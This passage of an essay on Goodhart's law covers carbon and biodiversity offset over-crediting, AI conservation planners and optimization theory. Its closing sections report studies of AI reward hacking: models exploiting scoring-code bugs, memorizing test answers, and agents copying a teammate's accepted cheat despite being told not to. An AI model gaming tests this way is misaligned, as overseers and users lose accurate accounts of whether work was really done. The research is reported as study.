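Developers in the United States can choose among markets as well as methods. *Selection and Over-Crediting in Forest-Based Carbon Offset Projects* (Song, Aldy and colleagues, 2026) covers 62 projects that earn credits by managing existing forest differently, usually by harvesting less. California's regulated market issues more than 80% of a project's credits at the start, based on how far the forest's carbon exceeds a baseline. The voluntary market issues less than 30% at the start and the rest as the forest stores more carbon.

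Owners chose between the markets accordingly. Forests that entered California's market had previously been gaining carbon relative to similar land, while those that entered the voluntary market had been losing it. An owner who has already let the trees grow gains most from a market that pays for carbon already in the forest.

Song and colleagues then simulated a forest in Maine whose owner had always harvested lightly, joined California's market and changed nothing. The owner earned 83 credits per hectare without reducing emissions, because the baseline assumed a harvest rate of 5% and the actual rate was 1%. Song and colleagues inferred that baseline from real project documents. This is a nearly pure case of Campbell's law, because the owner did nothing except choose where to enrol.

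When Song and colleagues applied stricter baselines that matched past harvesting across 20 states, credits fell by 76%, but real emission reductions also fell by 15% because fewer owners joined. Some of the excess credits had acted as a subsidy that attracted owners who did change their practices. A government that only wanted more carbon in forests might accept excess credits to get those additional reductions, but this is a bad trade if each credit permits a tonne of emissions elsewhere.

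*Bigger is Better*, a theoretical paper on avoided deforestation, shows that a buyer who distrusts the credits cannot reduce the fraction that are spurious by offering less for each one, while stringent baselines generally can reduce it. Suppose a credit sells for $10, and one owner has to give up $8 of timber income to earn it while another gives up nothing. If the buyer cuts the price to $7, the first owner drops out, leaving only the one who changes nothing.

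### Crediting whole states and countries

Certifiers are now replacing the first REDD+ methods with jurisdictional ones, which credit an entire country, state or province. The baseline is usually the jurisdiction's average annual deforestation over the previous five or six years. Nobody can pick a convenient reference area, and under the new rules data providers with no direct stake in the number of credits do the analysis. In Mongabay's *Setting the record straight on jurisdictional REDD+* (2025), supporters of Brazil's programmes stress that the credits come from verified drops in deforestation across the whole jurisdiction. Pankhurst's master's thesis, *Fewer Credits, More Credibility*, found that jurisdictional baselines give more conservative and appropriate estimates than project baselines.

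But satellite data can confirm that deforestation fell without showing why. The table compares two invented states with the same baseline, in thousands of hectares cleared.

| | State with falling clearing | State with rising clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Five reference years | 120, 110, 100, 90, 80 | 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 |
| Baseline (average) | 100 a year | 100 a year |
| Next five years with no new policy | 70, 60, 50, 40, 30 | 130, 140, 150, 160, 170 |
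| What the state does | Nothing new | Holds clearing at 120 a year |
| Forest credited as saved | 250 | 0 |
| Forest actually saved | 0 | 150 |

The state that does nothing sells credits for 250,000 hectares while the state that saves 150,000 hectares gets none, so if both governments can see their own deforestation trends, only the first has a reason to join. *Generating carbon finance through avoided deforestation*, written when such a scheme was still a proposal, warned that historical averages would create "hot air" by rewarding reductions that would have happened anyway.

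In a 2026 study, researchers tested how serious this is using satellite data from every jurisdiction eligible for these programmes in the voluntary market. Two simple measures predicted more than 30% of the error in the baselines. Governments that used those measures to decide whether to enrol could generate millions of credits for reductions that would have happened anyway. They have a financial incentive to do so, since buyers have already committed more than $3 billion to credits under one of the main standards. The researchers found no systematic evidence that governments had exploited these errors so far.

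That result is reassuring about past behaviour, but the rules still allow it. Enrolling a whole state is a slow political decision, and a government may have had other reasons for its timing. As the market grows and more officials and consultants learn how the formula works, more of them may use it.

The same research also found that in about half of the enrolled jurisdictions, deforestation rose significantly just before crediting began and then fell back. The researchers suggest that private landowners expected new restrictions and cleared land while they still could. Ecologists and economists have suspected that other policies have the same effect, and *Evidence of anticipatory forest use behaviours under policy introduction* sets out a plan for what it describes as the first synthesis of the evidence.

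A spike of this kind can produce credits without any lasting change. Suppose a third state clears a steady 100,000 hectares a year. In the last of the five reference years, landowners also clear 50,000 hectares that they would otherwise have cleared over the next five years. This raises the baseline, which is the average of the reference years, to 110,000 hectares. Clearing then falls to 90,000 hectares a year for five years, so the state earns credits for 20,000 hectares a year, or 100,000 in all. Total clearing over the ten years is unchanged, and some of the forest is lost sooner.

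Like the snake breeders, the landowners in that example responded to a policy and made the problem worse, in their case by changing the land. However, they were not trying to raise the metric and may never see any of the money. Someone checking whether the government had behaved honestly would also find nothing wrong. It therefore helps to define adversarial failure by the agents' separate aims rather than by an intention to cheat.

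Governments might have stronger reasons to manipulate later baselines than their first one. If a programme resets the baseline according to recent performance, a country that cuts deforestation sharply now will face a harder target next time. *Jurisdictional Reward Funds for Tropical Forest Conservation and Restoration* (Banerjee, Franks and colleagues, 2026) calls this a ratchet effect and argues that it leads countries to underperform on purpose. In the invented state where clearing is falling, five years of clearing an average of 50,000 hectares would halve the next baseline.

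Countries that have kept most of their forest have almost nothing to sell if their baseline is a historical average, so they have to argue that deforestation is about to rise. *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines* warns that this invites inflated baselines, and that forecasts for such countries vary so much that it is unclear which is right.

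There is still little evidence on what jurisdictional programmes have achieved. *Who gets credit for reduced deforestation?* (2026) evaluated the programme in East Kalimantan, an Indonesian province that was among the first subnational jurisdictions to receive payments for results. It detected no statistically significant effect during the crediting period of 2019 to 2024 or the two years before. Indonesia was reforming its forest policy nationally at the time, so a fall in deforestation below the historical average could easily have been unrelated to the province's own programme. A null result for one province doesn't prove that the programme failed, but it means the payments are being made before there is good evidence that the programme reduced deforestation.

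### Landholders who might have kept their trees anyway

Biodiversity offsets usually depend on volunteers, which creates the same opening. The best test comes from Victoria, Australia, where from 2002 developers who cleared native vegetation had to pay for improvements elsewhere. Victoria measured both the clearing and the improvements in habitat hectares, which multiply area by condition. Landholders earned credits for legally protecting existing vegetation, maintaining it and improving it. They also received some credits that represented no ecological gain and were only an incentive to take part.

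zu Ermgassen, Devenish and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation*, followed 196 parcels of land that became offsets between 2006 and 2008. On 142 of them, trees and shrubs already covered more than 95% of the land, so the offset could mainly help by avoiding losses. The other 54 had room for woody vegetation to regenerate.

They estimated the counterfactual in two ways. First, they matched each offset with a parcel that had similar rainfall, slope, soil, tree cover and distance from roads, drawn from more than 364,000 in the state. This controls for the land but not for its owner, and someone who volunteers for a conservation scheme may already be the kind of person who keeps cattle out of the woods. So they also compared the offsets with land that entered the scheme a decade later, between 2017 and 2019. Its owners had volunteered too,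 so they were probably more similar in attitude to the offset owners, though their land was less similar.

| Offsets | Extra woody vegetation compared with matched land | Extra woody vegetation compared with future offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided loss (2,702 ha) | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Regeneration (501 ha) | 138 ha (95 to 180) | 74 ha (19 to 97) |
| Regeneration, leaving out one burnt landholding | 120 ha (78 to 163) | No clear effect (−8 to 70) |

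The regeneration figures cover ten years, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The landholding burnt in the 2009 Black Saturday bushfires contained 12 of the offsets. Woody vegetation can grow back quickly after a fire, so the regrowth there could be mistaken for a result of the scheme.

Woody vegetation increased on the offsets, but it was also increasing across Victoria as the land recovered from a long drought that ended in 2010, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the policy look like a clear success. Even the most favourable estimate of the gain from the offsets, 180 hectares over a decade, is less than the 245 hectares of native vegetation that developers cleared in about a year, according to one government document. Some of the cleared vegetation was probably grassland, and satellites could not measure the condition of the vegetation, so zu Ermgassen and colleagues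 do not conclude that the policy missed its goal of a net gain, though they consider a net gain unlikely.

The estimated benefit of regeneration roughly halved when the comparison was with land whose owners volunteered later. Self-selection would produce this drop, and in interviews many Australian landholders say they join such schemes because they care about the land, which supports that explanation. But the future offsets were also smaller, had less tree cover and lay in different districts, which could explain the drop too. Some of their owners may also have started looking after their vegetation early, knowing that intact land would earn more credits, which would make the first offsets look less effective than they were. The data can't separate these explanations.

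If self-selection is the main reason, the failure fits Campbell's law even though the landholders have done nothing wrong. A landholder accepts money to keep an old wood they would never have cleared, and the harm comes when a developer uses the resulting credits to clear a different wood. The law-breakers in Victoria were mostly outside the scheme. The state's auditor found that native vegetation was declining mainly because of illegal clearing, which nobody was offsetting.

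Victoria's scoring made the selection problem worse by giving more credits for keeping existing vegetation than for growing new vegetation. Regulators had a sensible reason for this, because new plantings may fail and take decades to mature. But the owner of an intact wood can be paid for doing nothing new, whereas bare ground seldom becomes woodland without help. The scheme therefore gave the most credits to the kind of offset that had no detectable effect.

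Other offset schemes have had mixed results. Offsets in neighbouring New South Wales, which also rely mostly on avoided loss, will take 146 years to prevent as much clearing as they permitted, according to an estimate that zu Ermgassen and colleagues cite. But a nickel mine at Ambatovy in Madagascar appears to be on track to save as much forest as it destroyed. The mining company paid for a well-resourced project in a region where people were clearing forest rapidly, so there was clearing to prevent.

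England's market also depends on landowners who volunteer. Its baseline assumes that the land would otherwise stay the same, so a farmer who was already planning to let a field grow wild could sell the improvement to a developer.

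## What AI systems for conservation optimize today

Some AI planning software makes the same assumption, that land would stay as it is without a project. One example is CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial INtelligence), the program behind the restoration experiment in which a reward for carbon and low costs did little for threatened species. CAPTAIN uses reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, repeatedly takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's choices to increase the expected value of

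r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent is therefore an optimizer, and the reward is its metric.

Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, explain that the agent usually trains in a computer simulation. Training can take millions of steps, far more than any real forest or fishery could provide. The simulator also computes the reward, so the reward is only as good as the simulator's model of nature.

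### How CAPTAIN chooses land

The first version of CAPTAIN chose areas to protect. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) simulates a landscape as a grid of cells in which individual organisms die, reproduce and spread. The climate changes, and human disturbance increases over time, killing sensitive species faster and reducing the number of organisms each cell can hold.

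At each step, the agent receives survey results for every protection unit, a block of five by five cells. These include how many species in the unit are not yet protected elsewhere, how many are rare, and what the unit costs relative to the remaining budget. A small neural network turns each unit's results into a probability, and the agent protects one unit if it can afford to. Disturbance in that unit then drops and stays low, but protection does not affect climate change. In the main version, the reward is the number of species that avoid extinction.

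To train the network, CAPTAIN makes several copies, changes each copy's weights slightly at random, and runs a full simulation with each. It then moves the weights towards the changes that worked best:

new weights = old weights + 0.1 × average of [(copy's reward − recent average reward) × copy's random change]

In 250 simulations, the trained agent protected 26% more species on average than random choice did when it had a full survey at every step. The improvement was 24.9% when the agent had only species lists with the kind of errors citizen scientists make, and 20% when it had a single perfect survey at the start.

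CAPTAIN also outperformed Marxan, the reserve-selection program that Hermoso and colleagues used. When both programs spent the whole budget at once, CAPTAIN did better in 64% of simulations and reduced species loss by 9.2% on average. When both added one unit at a time, it did better in 77.2% and reduced the loss by 18.5%. The comparison favoured CAPTAIN, which had trained in the same simulator and for the same score. Marxan normally minimizes cost, so Silvestro and colleagues also had to adapt it to work within a fixed budget.

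CAPTAIN's trained network was then applied to 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar, with enough money to protect at most 10% of the land. CAPTAIN brought at least 10% of every species' range under protection in 68% of its runs, compared with at most 2% of Marxan's. The ranges came from distribution models, and the score was the share of each range inside protected units, so this is not a field result. That share can overstate survival even in the simulator. In one simulation with a changing climate, the protected units covered 447 species, but only 421 species survived.

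In the Madagascar test, land also cost more where human disturbance was greater, so the budget could buy the most land where there was little pressure. That could reproduce the bias towards remote places that Joppa and Pfaff found in real protected areas. The agent made a single decision with no simulated future, so the score did not reward it for preventing clearing.

The results changed a great deal when Silvestro and colleagues instead trained the agent to maximize protected area. It bought the cheapest cells and protected 27.6% more cells than random choice did, but lost 13.6% more species on average. Losses varied so much between simulations that this difference was not statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that maximizing area protected species no better than random choice did. That is still a problem, because governments have adopted protected area as a target.

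### The restoration and marine versions

The restoration version, which Silvestro and colleagues published in November 2026, reports how many species moved to a lower category of extinction risk. The simulator assigns the category largely by the share of a species' natural range made up of restored cells where it now lives. An Endangered species that occupies restored cells covering 30% of that range drops two categories, to Near Threatened, as long as its occupied range has not shrunk by more than a fifth. This is better than counting hectares because the species has to recolonize the land, but it is closer to a measure of coverage than to a Red List assessment of a real population.

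The biodiversity part of the reward has a related weakness, because it uses the share of each species' population that lives in restored cells. If 300 of a species' 1,000 plants live there, the share is 30%, and it would rise to 100% if the other 700 died. CAPTAIN can't exploit this because it can only restore land, but a planner that could also clear land might.

For a test on real data, Silvestro and colleagues used distribution models for 3,789 trees and shrubs in South America's Atlantic Forest. Most of the other inputs were proxies:

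- Land cover stood in for disturbance, with native forest scoring 0, tree plantations 0.5 and cropland 0.7.
- Travel time, elevation and crop value stood in for the cost of restoration.
- Each species' maximum height and wood density stood in for the carbon it stores.

The researchers had no data on how fast each species grows or how sensitive it is to disturbance, so they drew those numbers at random and repeated the analysis 30 times. The chosen land was 94% the same across runs when the reward covered carbon and cost, but only 74% the same when it covered biodiversity and cost. The predicted benefits also assume that the forest would not change without restoration. Four of the eight authors co-founded the company Captain Technologies, which is another reason to want independent tests.

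*Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) trained a newer version on marine data from New Zealand covering 583 species. In the simulator, 60 species ended up Critically Endangered without protection, and five or six with it. A different training method cut training time from about 58 hours to 19. But most of the ecological improvement over the older set-up came from letting the agent choose 50 cells at a time instead of 1,000.

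Quintero Ossa and colleagues also ran each plan through ten random patterns of disturbance, and the number of species in each risk category never changed. They attribute this to mild disturbances and the use of a single climate scenario, so the plans have yet to be tested under more severe disturbances or other climate scenarios. The simulated steps don't correspond to calendar years, so it is unclear how soon the predicted recoveries should appear.

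### Fishing quotas and deer hunts

A reward is easier to choose for a fishery, because the catch is a large part of what its managers want. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues began with a simulated fishery for which mathematicians have shown that the best rule is to leave a fixed amount of fish in the water each year and catch the rest. Their agent observed the size of the stock, set a quota and received the catch as its reward, with later catches discounted. Without access to the equations, it did as well as the best rule over 100 simulations. Its quotas were furthest from the best ones when stocks were very large, which was rare in training. An extremal failure could enter a learned policy in this way even if the policy performs well on average.

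The agent was then given historical estimates of Argentina's hake stock, which fell sharply between 1986 and 2014. It would have set much lower quotas than the real ones and eventually closed the fishery. Those decisions look sensible, but nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered under them.

In another simulation, an ecosystem slowly deteriorates towards a tipping point. The reward is the benefit from the ecosystem minus the cost of conservation, which rises with the square of the effort. The agent spent heavily near the tipping point and kept most simulated ecosystems above it. A fixed effort that exactly offset the deterioration did worse because random shocks eventually pushed most ecosystems past the tipping point. But in three of the agent's 100 runs, the ecosystem degraded so far that the agent stopped spending. Stopping was a reasonable response to this reward, but an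 agency with a legal duty to restore the ecosystem would need a different reward.

*Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024) uses a more realistic model of walleye, a freshwater fish, in Alberta, Canada. Walleye occasionally produce an enormous number of young, and the model gives this a 2.5% chance of happening each year. Each simulation lasts 1,000 years. Every year a simulated survey estimates the weight of the stock, and in one version also the average weight of a fish, with errors of about 10%. The agent then decides what fraction to harvest. The table compares rules tuned for total harvest with rules tuned for trophy fishing, where only fish older than ten years count.

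| Harvest rule | Score for total harvest | Score for trophy fish |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's default precautionary rule | 229 | 91 |
| Same fraction every year | 237 | 96 |
| Precautionary rule, tuned by computer | 253 | 89 |
| Learned rule using stock weight | 250 | 93 |
| Learned rule using stock weight and average fish weight | 249 | 127 |

The scores for total harvest varied by about 25 between simulations, so the differences in that column are small by comparison. A properly tuned simple rule did as well as a neural network. For trophy fish, the network that also had average weight as an input did about 30% better than the next-best rule. It stopped fishing after a large generation hatched until those fish were big, then took as much as 75% of them in a short burst. The model contains no other species, so the score would not reflect any harm the bursts did to the rest of the lake.

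*Pretty darn good control* (2023) addresses part of this problem by training agents on fisheries where several species interact. It argues that managers may do better with an approximate solution to a realistic model than with an exact solution to a simple one. That is plausible, but a more detailed model also has more parameters to estimate.

*Spread of Chronic Wasting Disease under Stochastic Environmental Conditions and its Control* (Yin, Marrero and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a fatal brain disease of deer that spreads through direct contact and contaminated ground. An agent manages a simulated population based on white-tailed deer in Texas. Each year it can change the hunting rate by up to 10% and adjust the decontamination effort. Hunting alone suppressed the disease but reduced the population by about 58%, so the metric improved at the animals' expense. Combining hunting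 with decontamination more than doubled the population and almost eliminated the disease. When Yin and colleagues added random variation, the combined policy contained the disease in about 80% of runs, while about 10% had large outbreaks.

This policy would be hard to use on wild deer. The agent receives an exact measure of environmental contamination, but Yin and colleagues note that no standard method exists for measuring this in the field. Heavy, sustained decontamination is also usually limited to deer farms. One useful safeguard is a cap that stops the agent from choosing a hunting rate that the model predicts would wipe out the deer. The cap applies whatever the reward is, but it depends on the model setting the extinction threshold correctly.

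### Maps made by machine learning

All these planners need real-world data, and machine learning increasingly supplies that too. TESSERA is a foundation model, a general-purpose model that analysts can adapt to many tasks. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Deep Embeddings for Tree Species Classification* (2025) describes how TESSERA takes a year of radar and optical satellite images and summarizes each 10-metre square of land as 128 numbers. It is trained to give similar numbers to different partial views of the same square in the same year. This training doesn't use biomass or species data, so analysts have to fit a second model that links the numbers to measurements from the ground or the air.

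*TESSERA* (2025) reports a typical biomass error of 27.4 tonnes per hectare, compared with 29.6 for AlphaEarth, a similar model from Google DeepMind. Its typical error for forest height in Borneo was 12.2 metres, the lowest of the models tested but still large. Results depend on how much reference data analysts have. In one test from *Analemma ∞* (2026), a benchmark for such models, the newest version of TESSERA scored 59.9 with all the labelled examples and 31.4 with 1% of them. Many of the places with the most species have few survey plots.

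How much an error matters depends on whether it averages out. If every 10-metre square had an independent error of 27 tonnes per hectare, the error in the average over 100 hectares, or 10,000 squares, would be 0.27 tonnes per hectare. Neighbouring squares usually have similar errors, so the real figure would be higher. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, and published height maps are biased. The map in *Wall-to-Wall Amazon Forest Height Mapping* (2025) has an average error of 3.7 metres, but it overestimates canopy of 5 to 15 metres by up to 5 metres and underestimates most trees above 50 metres.

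*Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* (2026) reports the same pattern in a global map from Meta and the World Resources Institute. At one Brazilian site, the map's heights were 11.9 metres too low on average, even after researchers shifted the map by one pixel to get the best match. At two other sites, some of the apparent overestimates may be real growth, because the reference measurements were seven and nine years older than the map. Where the bias is real, the map would understate the loss when young regrowth replaces tall forest, much as a saturated sensor does.

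These maps can be used directly in carbon crediting. One of TESSERA's developers argues in *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* that every REDD+ project can now be monitored against a counterfactual that changes as threats change. Fire caused 42% of global tree-cover loss in 2025, more than double its share 20 years earlier, and a baseline set in 2012 would not have accounted for that. Cheap monitoring removes one reason to rely on old forecasts, but someone still has to choose the comparison land, and that choice is open to the biases that Swinfield and colleagues found.

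Machine-learning models also identify animals in camera-trap photographs and sound recordings. CAPTAIN's results with citizen-science data suggest that moderate errors in species lists may do little harm to a plan. A classifier that consistently misses a quiet or rare species is more worrying.

### Who makes the decision

The table lists the main proxies each kind of system inherits and what happens to its output.

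| System | What it maximizes or predicts | Inherited proxies | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTAIN for protection | Species surviving in a simulator, or another chosen reward | Modelled ranges, share of range protected, cost of land | Governments and landowners, if they accept the plan |
| CAPTAIN for restoration | Weighted carbon, extinction risk and cost | Carbon estimated from tree size, share of population on restored land, unchanging baseline | The same |
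| Learned fishing rules | Simulated catch | Estimated stock size, a model of how fish reproduce | Nobody yet; the tests used simulations and past data |
| Learned deer management | Disease control in a simulator | Estimated infections and contamination | Nobody yet; the tests were simulations |
| TESSERA and canopy maps | Height, biomass or land cover | Satellite signals in place of carbon, and carbon in place of wildlife | Analysts, who choose how to use the maps |

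Quintero Ossa and colleagues say that CAPTAIN should inform people's decisions rather than carry them out, because turning a map into a protected area involves laws, politics and the people who live there. A reinforcement-learning planner for Canada has a similar role. It used data on habitat, carbon and surface water to produce six priority scenarios, according to the organization Sustainability in the Digital Age.

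In *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTAIN still has no effective way to account for local knowledge and preferences. They propose showing residents alternative plans and adding the residents' responses to the reward, but have not yet tried this in the field.

A few machines act on wildlife directly. In Australia, a device called the Felixer uses sensors to recognize feral cats and foxes and sprays them with poison, without a person approving each spray. Its task is narrow, and people decide where to put it and judge whether killing cats there is helping native animals.

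To steer a whole ecosystem, an AI system would have to measure many species continuously, choose among many kinds of intervention, carry them out and correct itself using the results. None of the planners described here does this outside a simulator, and even there each controls only one or two things, such as which cells to protect or how many deer to hunt. Measurement is the most automated part of conservation today. An official can reject a plan that puts a reserve on someone's farm, but is much less likely to notice that a map understates a forest's height by 12 metres.

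## Which failures grow as the optimizer gets stronger

A future system that managed a whole ecosystem could be stronger than today's planners in several ways, each of which would mainly worsen a different failure. It might compare more options, push the land further from its present state, change one feature of a habitat without disturbing the rest, or predict more accurately what auditors and landowners will do.

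| Capacity | Example in conservation | Failure it mainly feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Searching more options | Scoring every field in a country instead of 50 candidate sites | Regressional |
| Reaching more distant states | Growing forest denser than any that ecologists have surveyed | Extremal |
| Intervening more precisely | Helping only the species that a survey counts | Causal |
| Modelling the people who measure and respond | Predicting which baseline a certifier will approve | Adversarial |

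This pairing is an inference from Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions of the failures. It is also a simplification, because a program that searches more options will find more extreme ones, and a program that can predict auditors' reactions can search for scores they won't question.

### When further selection stops helping

Theorists have worked out the effects of search in the most detail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied what happens to the goal when a regulator accepts only options that score above a steadily rising threshold. The result depends on the tails of the goal and of the error, meaning how fast extreme values become rare. A bell curve has light tails, so values ten standard deviations from the average practically never occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, most values are modest and a few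 are enormous.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* distinguishes four outcomes as the threshold rises:

- With no Goodhart effect, the score still helps to rank the accepted options, and their average true value approaches the maximum.
- In the benign case, the correlation between score and true value among the accepted options fades to zero, but their average true value still approaches the maximum.
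- In the weak case, their average true value stays below some level short of the maximum.
- In the strong case, it falls towards the minimum.

The sampling error in a forest's carbon estimate is plausibly light-tailed. If field crews average measurements from many random plots, most of the errors cancel and the remaining error is close to a bell curve. When the true values also follow a bell curve and are independent of the errors, the true advantage of the sites a programme accepts is about k times the threshold, where k is the same fraction as in the regressional model. Doubling a high threshold therefore roughly doubles that advantage. In this benign case, scores become almost useless for ranking the sites that pass, but raising the threshold still selects better sites. If the true values and the errors have variances a and b and a covariance c, k becomes (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). With a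 = 4 and b = 1, k is 0.8 when the two are independent and 0.71 when c = 1.

Errors in deforestation baselines could be heavy-tailed. Most forecasts might be roughly right, while a few compound a mistaken growth rate for decades and are wrong by a factor of 50. This is a guess, and the 44 REDD+ projects are too few to settle it. To see why heavy tails would matter, suppose that true gains have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and that ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that 1% of baselines contain a gross error, so large and variable that it outweighs every real difference between sites.

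| Sites searched | What the best-looking site delivers, ordinary errors only | The same, with 1% gross errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.8 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 14.5 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 10.0 |

An agency that searches 1,000 sites will almost certainly find several with grossly wrong scores and pick one of them, which on average is no better than a site drawn at random. In this example it should stop at about 20 sites. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same rise and fall when the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law. Their rule of thumb for that situation is that accepting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. The fraction is about half for ρ = 0.9 and 14% for ρ = 0.99. The rule is an approximation for metrics that are already accurate, so it gives no useful number for a metric as inaccurate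 as England's biodiversity units.

The strong case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* needs a link between the goal and the error. Its example gives the largest errors to the worst options. If an option's true value is g, the chance that its error exceeds x is

exp(−g((x/η)^(b−1) − 1))

where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a thinner tail. True values average 1 and follow an exponential distribution, so the average true value of options with errors above x works out at (η/x)^(b−1). With b = 3, doubling a high threshold cuts the true value of what passes to about a quarter. With b = 4 it falls to about an eighth, so a thinner tail makes matters worse here. Avoided-deforestation credits might behave like this, because a forest under no threat has almost nothing to save and the most room for exaggeration.

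Heavy tails in the goal have the opposite effect. If a few valleys hold dozens of species found nowhere else, a very high score is more likely to reflect real biodiversity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the goal and the error both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the metric becomes an excellent guide to the goal at the highest scores.

### What happened when researchers turned up the pressure

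AI researchers can increase optimization pressure step by step and measure how well the goal is met, which is nearly impossible in a forest. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model in place of human judgement and called its score "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, for n up to 60,000.

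The gold score first rose and then fell. For the second method, it followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they held up under more pressure.

Gao and colleagues interpreted the result using the same four mechanisms. They attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure, because ordinary noise can make that score rise more slowly than the proxy score but can't make it fall. They expected no adversarial failure because their models were too weak for it. When they optimized a model with five times as many parameters against the same proxies, its gold score peaked at almost the same distance with almost the same gap, so size alone did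 not make over-optimization worse, although they compared only two sizes.

The amount of feedback behind the proxy also limits what optimization can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the true gain that grows roughly as

√min(D, log N)

where D is the distance measure before taking the square root and N is the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy. Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model, fitted the predicted dependence on N closely. By this formula, 500 times as much feedback raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Pushing D beyond log N brings no further gain and risks over-optimization.

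When an optimizer picks the best of n options, D is roughly log n − 1, so the number of options worth searching grows at most in proportion to the feedback. If this carries over to conservation, a programme that has checked its metric against wildlife at a few dozen sites has little reason to trust a search of a million fields. This is an inference from a model that assumes bell-curve values and pairwise comparisons, so it doesn't provide a quota for real programmes.

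*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an extremely capable agent with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes will produce a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. A central condition is that most possible outcomes are far worse than the present one. That is plausible for a rainforest, since most ways of rearranging one would ruin it. But the theorem concerns an agent that can reach almost any outcome, whereas CAPTAIN can only choose which cells to protect or restore.

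*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. The claim about the default goes further than the theorems, which make the outcome depend on tails and on how the error relates to the goal. Gao and colleagues provide a partial counterexample to the other claim, since they correctly predicted their curve up to n = 60,000 from data that stopped at 1,000. They could do so because they had the gold score. A conservation agency has no such score to fit a curve to, so the warning about the breaking point applies better there.

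### Cheating by capable models

The adversarial failure that Gao and colleagues left out has since appeared as reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. METR, an organization that tests advanced models, described several examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Models exploited bugs in the scoring code even though they could explain that users did not want this. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR later found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

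Plain instructions may not prevent reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes one set of results in which the hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

More capable models do not always cheat more. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, and exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, highlights that DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of it with further reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. The review does not infer any general effect of model size. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

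In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of a better model, more search and a bigger task. They gave coding agents 30 programs to write, from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not the tests that combined features as real users would. Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, but extra search did not reliably close it and sometimes widened it. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

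Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between simple and hidden test results reward hacking, which seems too broad. Some agents did memorize the test answers, but an honest agent that is bad at combining features would also pass the simple tests and fail the hidden ones. The distinction may matter little for conservation, since the wildlife is missing in both cases.

The most direct evidence on the fourth capacity comes from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026). In its test environment, visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, and only in models that also showed measurable signs of predicting what the evaluator would accept. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied how well the solution to a word game was hidden, and models cheated less often when it took more effort to find. Two of the five models cheated only when the solution file was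 in plain view, and then every time. More loopholes would presumably be easy for a more capable optimizer to find.

Cheating can also spread without any model becoming stronger. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and was told not to cheat to pass it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

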